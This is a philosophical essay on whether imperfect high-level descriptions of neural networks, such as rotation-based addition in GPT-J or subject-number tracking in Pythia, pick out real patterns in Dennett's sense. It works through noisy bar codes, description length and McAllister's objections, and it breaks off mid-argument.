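# Real patterns with noise as a model for approximate descriptions of neural networks

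## High-level descriptions of networks and Dennett's middle position

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett defined a real pattern as a regularity that allows a shorter description of some data than an item-by-item list, even after adding corrections for the cases the regularity gets wrong. Dennett wanted to explain in what sense people have beliefs, but his definition is also useful in research on neural networks. Researchers describe what happens inside a network in terms of algorithms, rules and concepts, and these descriptions nearly always turn out to be somewhat wrong. Dennett's definition offers a way to ask whether such a description can still pick out something real.

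### Networks and what people say about them

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the wanted ones. After training, the weights stay fixed. The intermediate numbers that the network computes between an input and its output are called activations, and these differ from input to input. The network computes them in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by its own weights, sums the products and passes the sums through a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. If the graphs were all straight lines, a single layer could replace the whole stack.

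A language model is a network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and puts out a probability for every possible next token. For each token it keeps a long row of numbers, the hidden state, to which every layer adds something. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write this as hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ, meaning that the hidden state after layer l is the state before it plus the outputs of an attention part (a) and a feed-forward part (m). The attention part, which consists of several units called heads, copies information from other tokens. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give the example "We were sitting on the river bank", where the state at "bank" takes in much information from "river" and little from "were". The feed-forward part works on one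 token at a time, and researchers call its individual sums neurons.

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation exactly, but the result is very large. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each, so an exact account of how it handles "37 + 45" includes more than 450,000 neuron activations for each token. This is why researchers are interested in high-level descriptions, which characterize a network in terms of an algorithm, rules or concepts instead of weights and activations. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), such a description consists of an algorithm and a mapping that ties each variable of the algorithm to particular activations. The mapping is called an alignment map below.

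"The network adds by rotating around a circle" is a description of this kind. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) explains it with a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. Each hour on a clock face takes up 30 degrees, so 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees. Three more hours add 90 degrees, and the total of 390 degrees is the same position as 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. A network adds in this way if its activations represent each number as an angle and its later layers add the two angles.

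Kantamneni and Tegmark found a more elaborate version in GPT-J. The hidden state for a number from 0 to 99 lies close to what they call a helix, which combines a straight line, along which the numbers increase, with four circles, on which they repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The circle with period 10 encodes the units digit, since numbers such as 37 and 47 fall at the same point on it. In their account, attention heads copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token, the feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

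This description fits GPT-J well, but not exactly. The model gets 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 sums right, whereas perfect rotation would get all of them right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most influential neurons with the values their formula predicts, the model reached roughly 75 per cent of the performance that the true values gave. They also could not isolate the central step, in which two helices are combined into a third. They suppose that the model uses an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but say they have not found it doing so.

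A description can also predict a network's answers correctly but misdescribe how the network computes them. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about cycles such as the months by first adding in base 10 and then converting the total to a place in the cycle. To find the month four months after November, it adds 11 + 4 to get 15, then converts 15 to March. Describing the model as adding around a circle of twelve months would predict the right answer but get the steps wrong.

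The other stock example comes from grammar. Saying that a model "tracks the subject of the sentence" means that it gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The keys to the cabinet", because it has registered the subject's number and carried that information to the verb's position. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested this on a small language model called pythia-1b. The model chose both verbs correctly in 94.8 per cent of such sentence pairs, and its errors occurred where the noun in between had the opposite number from the subject. They identified 18 neurons and one attention head inside the model. When they gave these parts the activations from the partner sentence, the model's preference between the verbs shifted 83 per cent as far as it does when the subject itself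 changes, a large effect for so few parts. Yao and colleagues do not call these parts the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

Even the description "tracks whether the subject is singular or plural" may be too strong. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied a still smaller relative, Pythia-70m, and looked for features, which are directions in the activations that each represent one property of the input. When they removed the "plural" features from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. Removing the corresponding "singular" features had less effect. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats a subject as singular when the mark is absent.

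Training rewards a network for its outputs and does not require its activations to match the variables of an algorithm that a person would write down. A high-level description is exactly true only if the network and the algorithm agree, under the alignment map, on every input and after every change that an experimenter might make. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accordingly describes work on large networks as a search for approximate agreement, which researchers can grade by the share of experimental changes whose effects match. But if the rotation description holds for three quarters of what GPT-J does, that grade does not settle whether there is rotation in GPT-J.

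### Dennett's dilemma and his answer

Dennett faced the same difficulty with beliefs. People predict one another's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires, and this practice, which philosophers call folk psychology, works very well, though not perfectly. But beliefs do not seem to correspond one-to-one with concrete items in the brain. Philosophers generally saw two options. Either each belief is identical with some concrete item in the brain, which science will find as it found viruses, or there are no beliefs. As Dennett put it, beliefs must be "vindicated along with the viruses or banished along with the banshees". He thought both options were too strong.

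Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point rather than a physical part of a body, but physicists cannot easily do without it. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, while Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett replied by asking what makes some abstract objects worth taking seriously and others not. For contrast, he invented "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that fits around all the socks he ever lost. This point is as well defined as any centre of gravity, but it doesn't make anything easier to predict.

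The definition of a real pattern makes this contrast calculable. Data contain a real pattern if there is "a description of the data that is more efficient than the bit ...", whether or not anyone has found it. The bit map lists every item in turn, and a more efficient description is one that takes fewer bits. If no such description exists, the data are random in the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's sense. The description may include a list of exceptions, as Dennett shows with some badly printed bar codes, so its length is the number of bits that state the pattern plus the number that list its errors. The part of the data that a pattern gets wrong or leaves out is noise relative to that pattern, regardless of its cause. An apparent regularity that gives no description shorter than the bit map is a bogus pattern.

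Dennett called the resulting position mild realism and placed it among four others. Jerry Fodor, the strongest realist, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern that folk psychology picks out also shows up, more cleanly, as structures in the brain. Donald Davidson held that beliefs are real and that two different schemes for ascribing them to a person conflict no more than Fahrenheit and Celsius do. Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only for those who see it. Paul Churchland held that neuroscience will find a pattern so much better that people will stop talking about beliefs.

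All but Rorty agree that folk psychology picks out a real pattern, but they disagree about what kind of pattern it is and what follows from that. Unlike Davidson, Dennett allows that two schemes may make different predictions about the same person, each with its own errors, without any further fact that makes one of them the true one.

The two ends of this range matter most for networks. A realist, in the sense used here, accepts "GPT-J adds by rotation" as true only if a distinct internal mechanism corresponds to it. The fit is imperfect, so a realist would keep looking for the exact mechanism. An eliminativist would drop the description, on the view that any high-level description without a clean lower-level counterpart should be discarded.

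### Gliders in the Game of Life

Dennett claimed that mild realism about beliefs is quite possibly right, because a parallel view can be shown to be right about simpler things. His main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway.

The game has no players and runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Time advances in ticks. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At the next tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. For example, a horizontal row of three cells that are on, with all other cells off, becomes a vertical column after one tick. The two end cells each have one neighbour on, so they turn off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells directly above and below it have three, so they turn on. After another tick, the column becomes a row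 again.

A glider has five cells: three in a row, a fourth directly above the right-hand end, and a fifth diagonally up and to the left of the fourth. After four applications of the rule, the same shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right. Anyone watching the screen sees a small object move southeast, even though the cells are fixed places on the grid.

Suppose a grid of 200 by 200 cells holds one glider near its top left corner, and someone wants to predict the grid after 400 ticks. Working cell by cell means counting neighbours for 40,000 cells at each of 400 ticks, or 16 million counts. Checking only the 25 cells in and around the glider still takes 10,000 counts. Someone who treats the glider as a single object divides 400 by 4 and moves the shape 100 cells down and 100 across.

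Unlike the cell rule, this shortcut can fail. Another configuration, the eater, destroys a glider in four ticks and then repairs itself. If one lies in the glider's path, the prediction is wrong. Stray cells left over from earlier events can also break a glider. Generalizations about gliders therefore need a "usually" or a "provided nothing encroaches", as Dennett remarks, while the rule for cells holds without exception, even during a collision. Adding a law about eaters reduces the mistakes but makes the description longer. There is no handy law for debris of arbitrary shape, so predicting its effects requires going back to the cells.

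High-level descriptions save more work as configurations get larger. A Game of Life grid can in principle hold a general-purpose computer built from patterns such as gliders and eaters. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would take about 10¹³ cells. If such a computer is programmed to play chess, a spectator who knows what it is can predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction will sometimes fail, because the program plays imperfectly or because debris drifts in and breaks the machine. Dennett thinks folk psychology relates to the brain much as the spectator's method relates to the cells. We can easily predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick, but trying to predict it from photons and neurotransmitters is hopeless.

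In Conway's Game of Life, the rule and the starting grid already describe the whole history in very few bits and without error. A description in terms of gliders is far shorter than a cell-by-cell record of every tick, but compared with the rule and starting grid, it mainly saves computation. A trained network's "rule" is itself enormous because it includes billions of weights. In that respect, the network looks more like a brain than like Conway's grid. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics who doubted whether real patterns suit the study of language in minds and networks, makes the related point that although the Game of Life is simple underneath, beliefs and desires are also standard examples of real patterns, and what lies beneath them is notoriously complex.

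### What the definition leaves open for networks

Dennett's view is in active use. In April 2026 MIT Press published *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, edited by Millhouse, Petersen and Ross (2026), which the publisher describes as the first book on the topic. It covers subjects from physics and biological species to the possibility of understanding in large neural networks. It grew out of a 2022 conference at the Santa Fe Institute, and Dennett died before he could write his planned replies to each chapter. Tyler Millhouse, one of the editors, said in an interview with the University of Arizona College of Information Science, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), that publications on real patterns have grown rapidly over the last decade. He thinks information theory can help show in what sense imperfect and idealized models tell us about reality, whereas many people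 conclude that all models are to some extent useful fictions.

Three questions stand between the definition and a verdict on any particular network.

In principle, the definition limits how much error a real pattern may carry, because recording errors takes bits, and a pattern is no longer real if its exceptions use up all the bits it saves. The limit may be very generous. McAllister's (2026) chapter in the MIT Press volume is titled *Is any pattern nonreal?* For networks, it is also hard to say what the data are. The reported figures measure different things, and none is a number of bits. The 80.5 per cent for GPT-J counts correct sums, the 75 per cent compares two performances of a model under experiment, and the 83 per cent for pythia-1b measures a shift in preference between two verbs.

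Dennett rests his case on prediction, and he adds in a footnote that whoever finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. The months of the year example gives reason to be cautious about that step. A rule about a circle of twelve compresses a table of correct answers very well, but Llama-3.1-8B does not get its answers that way. Someone who only wants to predict the answers can ignore this difference, but it matters for explaining how the model produces them, or what it would do if an experimenter changed the intermediate total.

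Dennett's answer to whether a pattern is in the network or in the interpreter has an objective side and a pragmatic one. Whether a shorter description exists is a mathematical fact, as Gładziejewski (2025) stresses in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*. The choice among several short descriptions depends on the user's aims and limits: how much detail they can do without, how serious a mistake would be, and how much calculation they can manage. The two sides are fairly easy to separate for beliefs and gliders but less so for networks, because the researcher also chooses the alignment map, and a sufficiently complicated map might itself contain the algorithm that the researcher then claims to find in the activations.

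## Six noisy bar codes: how much error a pattern can carry

### The frames and the noise in them

Dennett developed his definition using six black-and-white pictures, which he calls frames. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. A computer program printed every row as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, so a frame without errors would show five vertical black bars separated by white gaps. He named this pattern bar code and had the program add random errors, more in some frames than in others.

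A reader's notes on the reprint in Bedau and Humphreys (2008), *Emergence*, give the noise as 25 per cent for frame A, 10 for B, 25 for C, 1 for D, 33 for E and 50 for F. The wording of Dennett's 1991 paper fits these figures. He mentions 25 per cent for A and C, says that D shows the pattern almost perfectly, and says that nobody could tell F from random dots. He also lists the first few wrong dots in two of the frames. In A they are the 7th, 8th and 11th, about what one would expect if a quarter of the dots are wrong. In D they are the 57th and 88th, which is plausible if the whole frame has only about nine wrong dots.

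The paper never defines "noise ratio". It could mean the share of dots the program flipped between black and white, or the share it replaced with dots chosen by coin toss, half of which would be right by luck. The figures must refer to flipped dots, because frame F, with a ratio of 50 per cent, looks like pure noise. If the program flipped each dot with a probability of one half, every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and the bars vanish. If it had replaced half of the dots at random, three quarters of them would still be right, and F would look much like A. Since the ratio counts flipped dots, 50 per cent is the worst possible noise. A frame with 99 per cent of its dots flipped is a nearly perfect negative of bar code, which one extra instruction ("invert") corrects.

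Dennett made F with the same program as the other five frames and changed only the noise setting, but he resists saying that F still contains a bar code that nobody can see. He thinks of a pattern as something an observer could in principle pick out, even if people would find it hard. If someone wrote the 900 bits of frame B as hexadecimal digits, one for every four bits, hardly anyone would notice the stripes, although the bits would be the same. He therefore needs a test that depends neither on how a frame was made nor on how it looks, and he takes it from Chaitin.

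### What the errors cost in bits

Chaitin calls a series of digits random if the shortest computer program that produces it has about as many bits as the series itself. A million repetitions of "01" are not random, because a very short program, "print 01 a million times", produces them. A program that prints a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole record.

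Copying out a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. For frame D, Dennett proposes sending the words "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white, etc." and a list of exceptions. Statisticians use the same kind of two-part description when they apply the minimum description length principle, which is to choose the model for which the two parts together take the fewest bits (Grünwald 2004, *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*).

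In a footnote, Dennett rules out the even shorter method of calling the frames A to F and sending one letter, because the code has to work for any frame that might turn up. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots, so a system that names each of them needs names of up to 900 bits. A short name for one frame works only if the receiver already has the frame.

The length of the two-part description depends on how the exceptions are listed. Giving the position of one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing the nine or so exceptions in D takes about 90 bits, far fewer than the 900 needed to record every dot. B has about 90 exceptions, so listing them takes about 900 bits, as many as recording every dot. For A and C, the list alone would take about 2,250 bits. Dennett writes as if the two-part description stopped being shorter only at F, but this holds only with a better code than a list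 of positions. He leaves room for one with the phrase "suitably encoded".

The better code makes use of how rare the errors are. If each dot has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, then the most efficient code spends log₂(1/p) bits on a wrong dot and log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits on a right one. (A code can reach such fractions of a bit by handling many dots together.) At 1 per cent, a wrong dot costs 6.64 bits and a right one 0.0145. Nine wrong dots and 891 right ones then cost 59.8 + 12.9 bits, or about 73. The average cost per dot is the binary entropy:

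H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is 0 when no dot is wrong and rises to 1 when half of them are. Describing the errors in a whole frame takes 900 × H(p) bits on average.

| Frame | Share of dots flipped | Expected wrong dots | Bits for the errors | Bits left to state the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
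| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The first errors add the most to the description's length. When a tenth of the dots are wrong, listing the errors takes nearly half the length of the bit map, and when a quarter are wrong, it takes four fifths. Anyone can see the bars in frame A, yet even if stating the pattern took no bits at all, the description would be less than a fifth shorter than the bit map. Tyler Millhouse, co-editor of the MIT Press volume, got a similar curve by compressing image files. In his figure, reproduced in Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?*, six images with rising noise take up 65 KB each before compression and 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB after it.

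Strictly, frame F is not random in Chaitin's sense. The noise in the frames came from a pseudo-random generator, a short routine whose output looks random, and Dennett points out in another footnote that anyone who has the routine can reproduce its output exactly. Someone who knew the routine and its starting number could describe F as bar code plus that routine, probably in far fewer than 900 bits. F therefore contains a real pattern under his definition, which counts descriptions that nobody has found. His verdict on F holds for descriptions that list the errors, and it would hold without this qualification if he had generated the noise by tossing real coins.

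The same difficulty affects any claim that some data have no pattern. Producing a shorter description proves that a pattern is real, but Chaitin showed that for long enough series, it is impossible to prove that no shorter description exists. No set of axioms suffices to prove that a particular series is much more complex than the axioms themselves. We can therefore safely call a proposed regularity bogus if its description turns out too long, but we can't safely conclude that the data have no pattern at all.

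### How much error is too much

Let K be the number of bits needed to state the pattern and n the number of dots. The two-part description takes K + nH(p) bits and the bit map takes n, so the pattern is real if

n(1 − H(p)) > K.

Dennett does not give a value for K. If it is 40 bits, which might be enough in a code designed for stripes, frame E passes, since 77 is more than 40, and a 900-dot frame can pass with up to about 38 per cent of its dots wrong. If the sender instead spells out Dennett's 57-character English phrase at eight bits per character, K is 456 bits. Frame B then passes by only 22 bits, and A, C and E fail, although their dots have not changed.

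Chaitin has an answer to this worry. Translating a description from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, namely the length of a translation manual, and a fixed number matters less and less as the data grow. This is true, but 900 dots are too few for it to help. The limits for larger frames with the same stripes show how the difference shrinks:

| Number of dots | Highest tolerable error, K = 40 | Highest tolerable error, K = 456 |
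|---|---|---|
| 900 | 38% | 11% |
| 9,000 | 46% | 37% |
| 90,000 | 49% | 46% |

When K is small compared with n, the limit is close to ½ − √(0.35K/n). A hundred times as much data brings it ten times closer to 50 per cent. How much error a pattern can carry therefore depends on how much data it covers and how many bits it takes to state, so the definition sets no fixed error threshold. McAllister, who thinks that every pattern is real, objects that a conventional cut-off such as 10 per cent cannot settle what exists. The break-even point is less open to that objection because it follows from the definition once the data and the language are fixed, but somebody still has to choose the language.

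The test becomes very easy to pass when there is plenty of data. If a bar code has 90,000 dots and 48 per cent of them are wrong, listing the errors takes 104 fewer bits than listing every dot. Stating the pattern takes 40 bits, which leaves a saving of 64. The pattern is therefore real by the definition, though it shortens the description by less than 0.1 per cent.

Even such a small saving can be good evidence that the regularity is no coincidence. Because there are so few short programs, fewer than one series in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Frame E saves 37 bits with K = 40, and fewer than one in 68 billion possible frames can be shortened by that much. This holds only if the sender fixed the language before looking at the frame. Otherwise he could invent a language in which that frame has a short name. A pattern that passes the test is very unlikely to be an accident,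 but it may still describe very little of the data. How good a description it gives depends on how many bits it saves out of the total.

All of these figures assume that each dot is wrong independently of the others. If the 225 wrong dots in a frame like A were the last 225, the sender could write "invert the last 225", which takes a few dozen bits at most instead of 730. So the error rate alone does not determine the description length. Pythia-1b's errors in choosing verbs occurred where a noun of the opposite grammatical number stood between the subject and the verb, so they would take fewer bits to list than the same number of errors scattered at random.

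### Jones and Brown

When the errors have a pattern of their own, two people can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on the bar code pattern with the noise level of frame E, and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has noticed a progression in what Jones takes for random noise. He uses a much more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown tells Jones that the noise is really pattern and that Jones's own pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion, yet he is getting just as rich as Brown, perhaps richer, by using a simpler system and making more bets.

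Dennett calls both patterns real because each man does better than chance over the long run if he allows for his own error rate. Choosing between them is a practical matter, and scientists often choose as Jones does. They treat an inherited trait as caused by a single gene, or people in a market as perfectly rational, even when they know the error rate is high.

Both patterns are also real when judged by description length, but this measure can rank them. Brown's errors, at 5 per cent of 900 dots, take 258 bits to encode, while Jones's take 823. If Jones's pattern takes 40 bits to state, his total is 863. Brown's total is lower if his pattern takes no more than about 605 bits. If it takes between 606 and 642, Brown's description is still shorter than the bit map, but Jones's is shorter still, despite having more than six times as many errors. More data would favour Brown, because he has to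 state his complicated pattern only once.

The remark about getting rich can also be made exact. Suppose Jones and Brown can both bet at even odds. Someone who is wrong with probability p does best to stake a fraction 1 − 2p of his money each time. His money then grows on average by a factor of 2^(1 − H(p)) per bet, where the exponent is the number of bits his pattern saves per dot. Jones stakes 34 per cent and doubles his money about every twelve bets, while Brown stakes 90 per cent and doubles his about every 1.4 bets. Jones can keep up only if his system is simple enough to let him place more than eight bets for each one of Brown's.

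Brown's pattern includes Jones's and adds to it, so the two do not really compete. Dennett gives an example of real competition in which Jones and Brown interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones disagrees. If Brown turns out to be right, Jones may attribute his own failure to noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what Ella would order in a restaurant. Dennett holds that if each is right in about as many of their disagreements as the other, and neither can find any regularity in who is right, there is no deeper fact about which interpretation is correct.

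A small calculation supports Dennett here. Suppose the two men each make the same 900 yes-or-no predictions, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other. If each interpretation takes 40 bits to state, a description that uses one interpretation and corrects its errors takes 690 bits. A description that uses both takes 80 bits to state them but only 486 to correct the errors, for a total of 566. The corrections are shorter because the men are right 94 per cent of the time when they agree, and only when they disagree is each equally likely to be right. The shortest of these three descriptions therefore includes both interpretations, without ranking one above the other. This may also be a reason to look for a third interpretation that explains why both work as well as they do, and Dennett's argument doesn't rule one out.

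### One frame or the whole family

Dennett distinguishes three attitudes that someone describing frame A might take toward its noise. Someone who wants an exact copy will describe it as bar code with exceptions at 7, 8, 11 and so on. Someone who cares how much noise there is but not where it falls can describe it fully as "bar code with 25% noise", and for that person frames A and C show the same pattern. Someone who disregards the noise can simply say "bar code". To illustrate the second attitude, Dennett misspells a sentence about a copy editor and asks that it be printed with errors, though he does not mind which ones.

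Only the first attitude requires a list of errors. Under the second, the few bits that state "25%" replace the 730 bits for A's errors. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made this point in The Bactra Review, in his review of Dennett's essay collection *Brainchildren*. He wrote that Dennett's definition concerns a single instance of a signal, and that reproducing a statistical ensemble is different and somewhat easier. An ensemble is the family of frames that the same process might have produced, each with its probability. Randomness is then "eminently compressible", because you can model coin tossing by tossing a coin.

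If so, the comparison with the bit map no longer separates real patterns from bogus ones. "Toss a coin for each dot" is a very short description of the family that frame F belongs to, and every other family that a simple process produces would pass too. A test for ensembles has to be based on prediction instead. The Bactra Review points to a technique developed by the physicist James Crutchfield, which finds the smallest model with as much predictive power as the signal allows. The technique treats two pasts as the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows.

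Predicting the next dots in noisy bar code requires knowing how far along the row of ninety the printer has got, because that determines where the coming bars will be. The smallest fully predictive model therefore has 90 states. At 50 per cent noise the place in the row makes no difference, and the model shrinks to a single state. The technique thus distinguishes F from the other frames without counting errors. It also tolerates any amount of noise below 50 per cent. Dennett's break-even limit approaches the same value as the data grow, so the two methods agree in the long run. They differ for a single frame of 900 dots, which is too small a sample for anyone to tell 49 per cent noise from 50.

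Shalizi and Crutchfield later proved that the smallest fully predictive model is unique, apart from cases with probability zero. In an addendum to The Bactra Review, Shalizi declined to say where this leaves Dennett. The proof does not refute Jones, though it looks awkward for someone who believes in equally good rival patterns. It concerns models that use all the predictive information in the signal, and Jones gives some of it up to save effort. *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems* (Crutchfield, James and colleagues, 2014) discusses this technique together with predictive rate-distortion theory, which deals with how much predictive power a model must lose as it shrinks. Jones and Brown can make different trades between size and predictive power without either making a mistake.

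To think in ensembles, one has to know which ensemble a frame belongs to. Frame A by itself could belong to "bar code with 25% noise" or to many others. Dennett calls a frame a window on an indefinitely larger world of further data, and his bettors need that larger world because they bet on dots they have not seen. Some data sets have nothing beyond them. The 10,000 sums on which Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J are all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, whereas nobody could write down all the sentences in which a model has to choose a verb.

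### Whether models are compressed data

Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, questions Dennett's view that high-level models, which are much simpler than low-level ones, are compressed representations of a system's fine-grained behavior. This view lets Dennett conclude that a successful high-level model depends on a pattern in that behavior, because data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern. Millhouse argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this view of models and undermines the usual justification for real patterns. The paper's citations include studies of face recognition, short personality questionnaires and the detection of cats in photographs.

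A cat detector illustrates the problem. It takes a photograph and outputs "cat" or "no cat". Nobody could rebuild the photographs from its answers, and a list of everything the answers leave out would amount to the photographs. At most, the detector compresses the list of correct labels for someone who already has the photographs.

Even that is doubtful. Labels for 50,000 photographs take 50,000 bits, at one bit each. A network with a million weights, at 16 bits per weight, takes 16 million bits. K is then 320 times as large as n, so describing the labels with the network would take more bits than listing them, even if the network made no errors. Data scientists would still call the network a success if it labelled new photographs correctly. They would be testing whether its pattern is projectible, meaning that it predicts cases beyond those in which it was found, rather than whether it gives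 a short description of the old ones.

In Dennett's defence, some data scientists do select patterns by compression. Galbrun (2020), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, surveys a field where choosing among patterns is a major challenge and researchers use description length to find small sets of good ones. Millhouse knows that others have treated modelling as compression, but he thinks their proposals differ from Dennett's in important ways.

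The other defence is that the sender need not transmit the weights. Sender and receiver can both start from the same short training program. The receiver's copy of the network predicts the first label, the sender corrects it if necessary, and both copies train on the correct label before going on to the second. Besides the program, the sender has to transmit only the corrections. If the network learns to predict well, the total falls below 50,000 bits however many weights it has. This shows that the labels contain a pattern given the photographs, but not that the trained network is a short statement of that pattern, because the short part of the message is the training program.

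Millhouse's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a high-level model is a compressed copy of everything beneath it. A spectator who predicts the moves of the chess computer built in the Game of Life has compressed the moves, not the trillions of cells. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that a pattern is real relative to stated data and a stated way of listing errors. The arithmetic of the six frames depends only on this narrower claim. Shalizi's point also helps answer the objection, since a model that predicts new members of a family can be good without reproducing any one of them.

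Millhouse still defended the programme in his interview with the University of Arizona College of Information Science. According to the Santa Fe Institute, he holds that compressibility alone is not enough to make a pattern real. Geometry Matters summarizes his addition as the idea that the more complicated the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. This makes no difference for the frames, because a black dot needs no interpretation, but in a network a researcher first has to decide which activations count as black.

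## Sea-surface heights: choosing among many patterns in the same data

Jones and Brown bet successfully on two different patterns in the same series of dots. McAllister thinks scientists are constantly in the same position, and that nothing in the data justifies calling some patterns real and others bogus. His main example is sea-surface height.

### Three patterns in one ocean

McAllister picks out three kinds of pattern in oceanographers' measurements of sea-surface height around the globe. The largest is an ellipsoid, or slightly flattened sphere. Mean sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates. The second pattern consists of broad hills and valleys on this ellipsoid. The sea around Iceland stands some 150 metres higher than the sea around Sri Lanka because the crust and mantle contain more mass in some places than in others, so gravity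 varies. The third consists of far smaller local differences, which oceanographers attribute to tides, currents, wind, air pressure, and the temperature and salt content of the water. For example, the sea is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end.

McAllister sees a trade-off here between simplicity and noise. The ellipsoid is easy to state but misses the actual heights by many metres, while the finer patterns are more complicated but follow the measurements more closely. A rough calculation gives the trade-off in bits. Suppose a satellite records a million heights to the nearest centimetre. Recording each height within a range of 20 kilometres, or two million centimetres, takes about 21 bits. If the sea stays within 100 metres of the ellipsoid, recording each departure from it takes about 14 bits. If a map of the hills and valleys brings the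 departures within a metre, each takes about 8. Each step saves more than six million bits in total. The ellipsoid might take 50 bits to state and the map a few hundred thousand, so both are real patterns by Dennett's definition, and they don't compete because the map corrects the ellipsoid.

The trade-off holds only if each finer pattern includes the coarser ones. The difference at Panama, taken alone, is an extremely noisy pattern of global sea height because it leaves the whole ellipsoid in the remainder.

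### Every pattern in every data set

McAllister writes a data set as the sum of a pattern and a remainder:

E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x)

E is the list of measurements, A is the pattern, and R_A is what is left after subtracting A from E, item by item. He calls the remainder noise, without implying that anyone made a mistake.

Every data set contains every pattern of the same size, with more or less noise, because any difference between the pattern and the data can be counted as noise. If the measurements are 3, 5, 4, 6, subtracting the pattern 3, 3, 3, 3 leaves noise of 0, 2, 1, 3, and subtracting the pattern 1, 9, 1, 9 leaves noise of 2, −4, 3, −3. In both cases, adding the noise to the pattern gives back the exact measurements, and this works for any other four numbers. Similarly, any of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames in Dennett's example can be the pattern, and the noise marks the dots where that frame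 differs from the data.

### McAllister's case against a dividing line

Most philosophers who write about patterns think that only some patterns correspond to structures in the world. McAllister replies that they must then be able to say how those patterns differ from the rest. He requires that their answer not depend on anyone's preferences or assume that the world contains particular structures, since the patterns are supposed to reveal those structures.

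His demand for a detectable difference comes from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists thought a magnet moving past a wire and a wire moving past a magnet produced currents by two mechanisms. The instrument readings were the same in both cases, and in 1905 Einstein concluded there was only one phenomenon.

A noise threshold such as 10 per cent fails the second condition, because somebody has to pick the number. Scientists don't follow any such threshold either. McAllister (2009) points out in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us about the structure of the world?* that air temperature records contain a daily cycle, a yearly cycle, the irregular El Niño events and the warming of the twentieth century. The warming appears with much more noise than the daily cycle, but few people would say it is evidence of nothing.

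Projectibility looks like a more promising test of which patterns are real, but McAllister rejects it. Suppose patterns P and Q both appear in one data set with 10 per cent noise. In the next data set, P again has 10 per cent noise but Q has 40. We would normally say that P is projectible and Q is not. McAllister answers that Q is still in the second data set, since every data set contains it with some level of noise, and that we have only learned that Q is noisier than we thought. Calling P real and Q bogus for this reason means setting a noise threshold at 10 per cent, which is again a matter of convention. He adds that the order of observations cannot matter. A data set of all the observations anyone will ever make would leave nothing to predict, but we could still ask which of its patterns are real.

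This argument relies on an unusually strict definition of projectibility. McAllister requires that the noise not rise above its earlier level, whereas Dennett only requires predictions that are better than chance, and convention doesn't determine what counts as chance. Someone might write down 90 coin tosses and bet that the next 90 will repeat them. His pattern had no errors in the old tosses but will be wrong about half the time in the new ones, so he can't make money from it. A bettor whose pattern goes from 10 to 40 per cent noise still makes money. The data set of all observations is also less of a problem than it seems. A pattern that copies 90 tosses takes 90 bits to state and saves 90 bits, so it gains nothing whichever tosses came first.

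### An example in which the bogus pattern wins

McAllister's argument against description length is more original. Suppose a structure A in the world causes a pattern P, while nothing causes a rival pattern Q. Other causes, which he calls B, produce the noise around P. In one experiment, P gives the shortest description of the data. But if a suitable set of different causes, B′, replaces B while A stays the same, Q gives the shortest description. Choosing the shortest description would then mean choosing the bogus pattern, although A still produces P.

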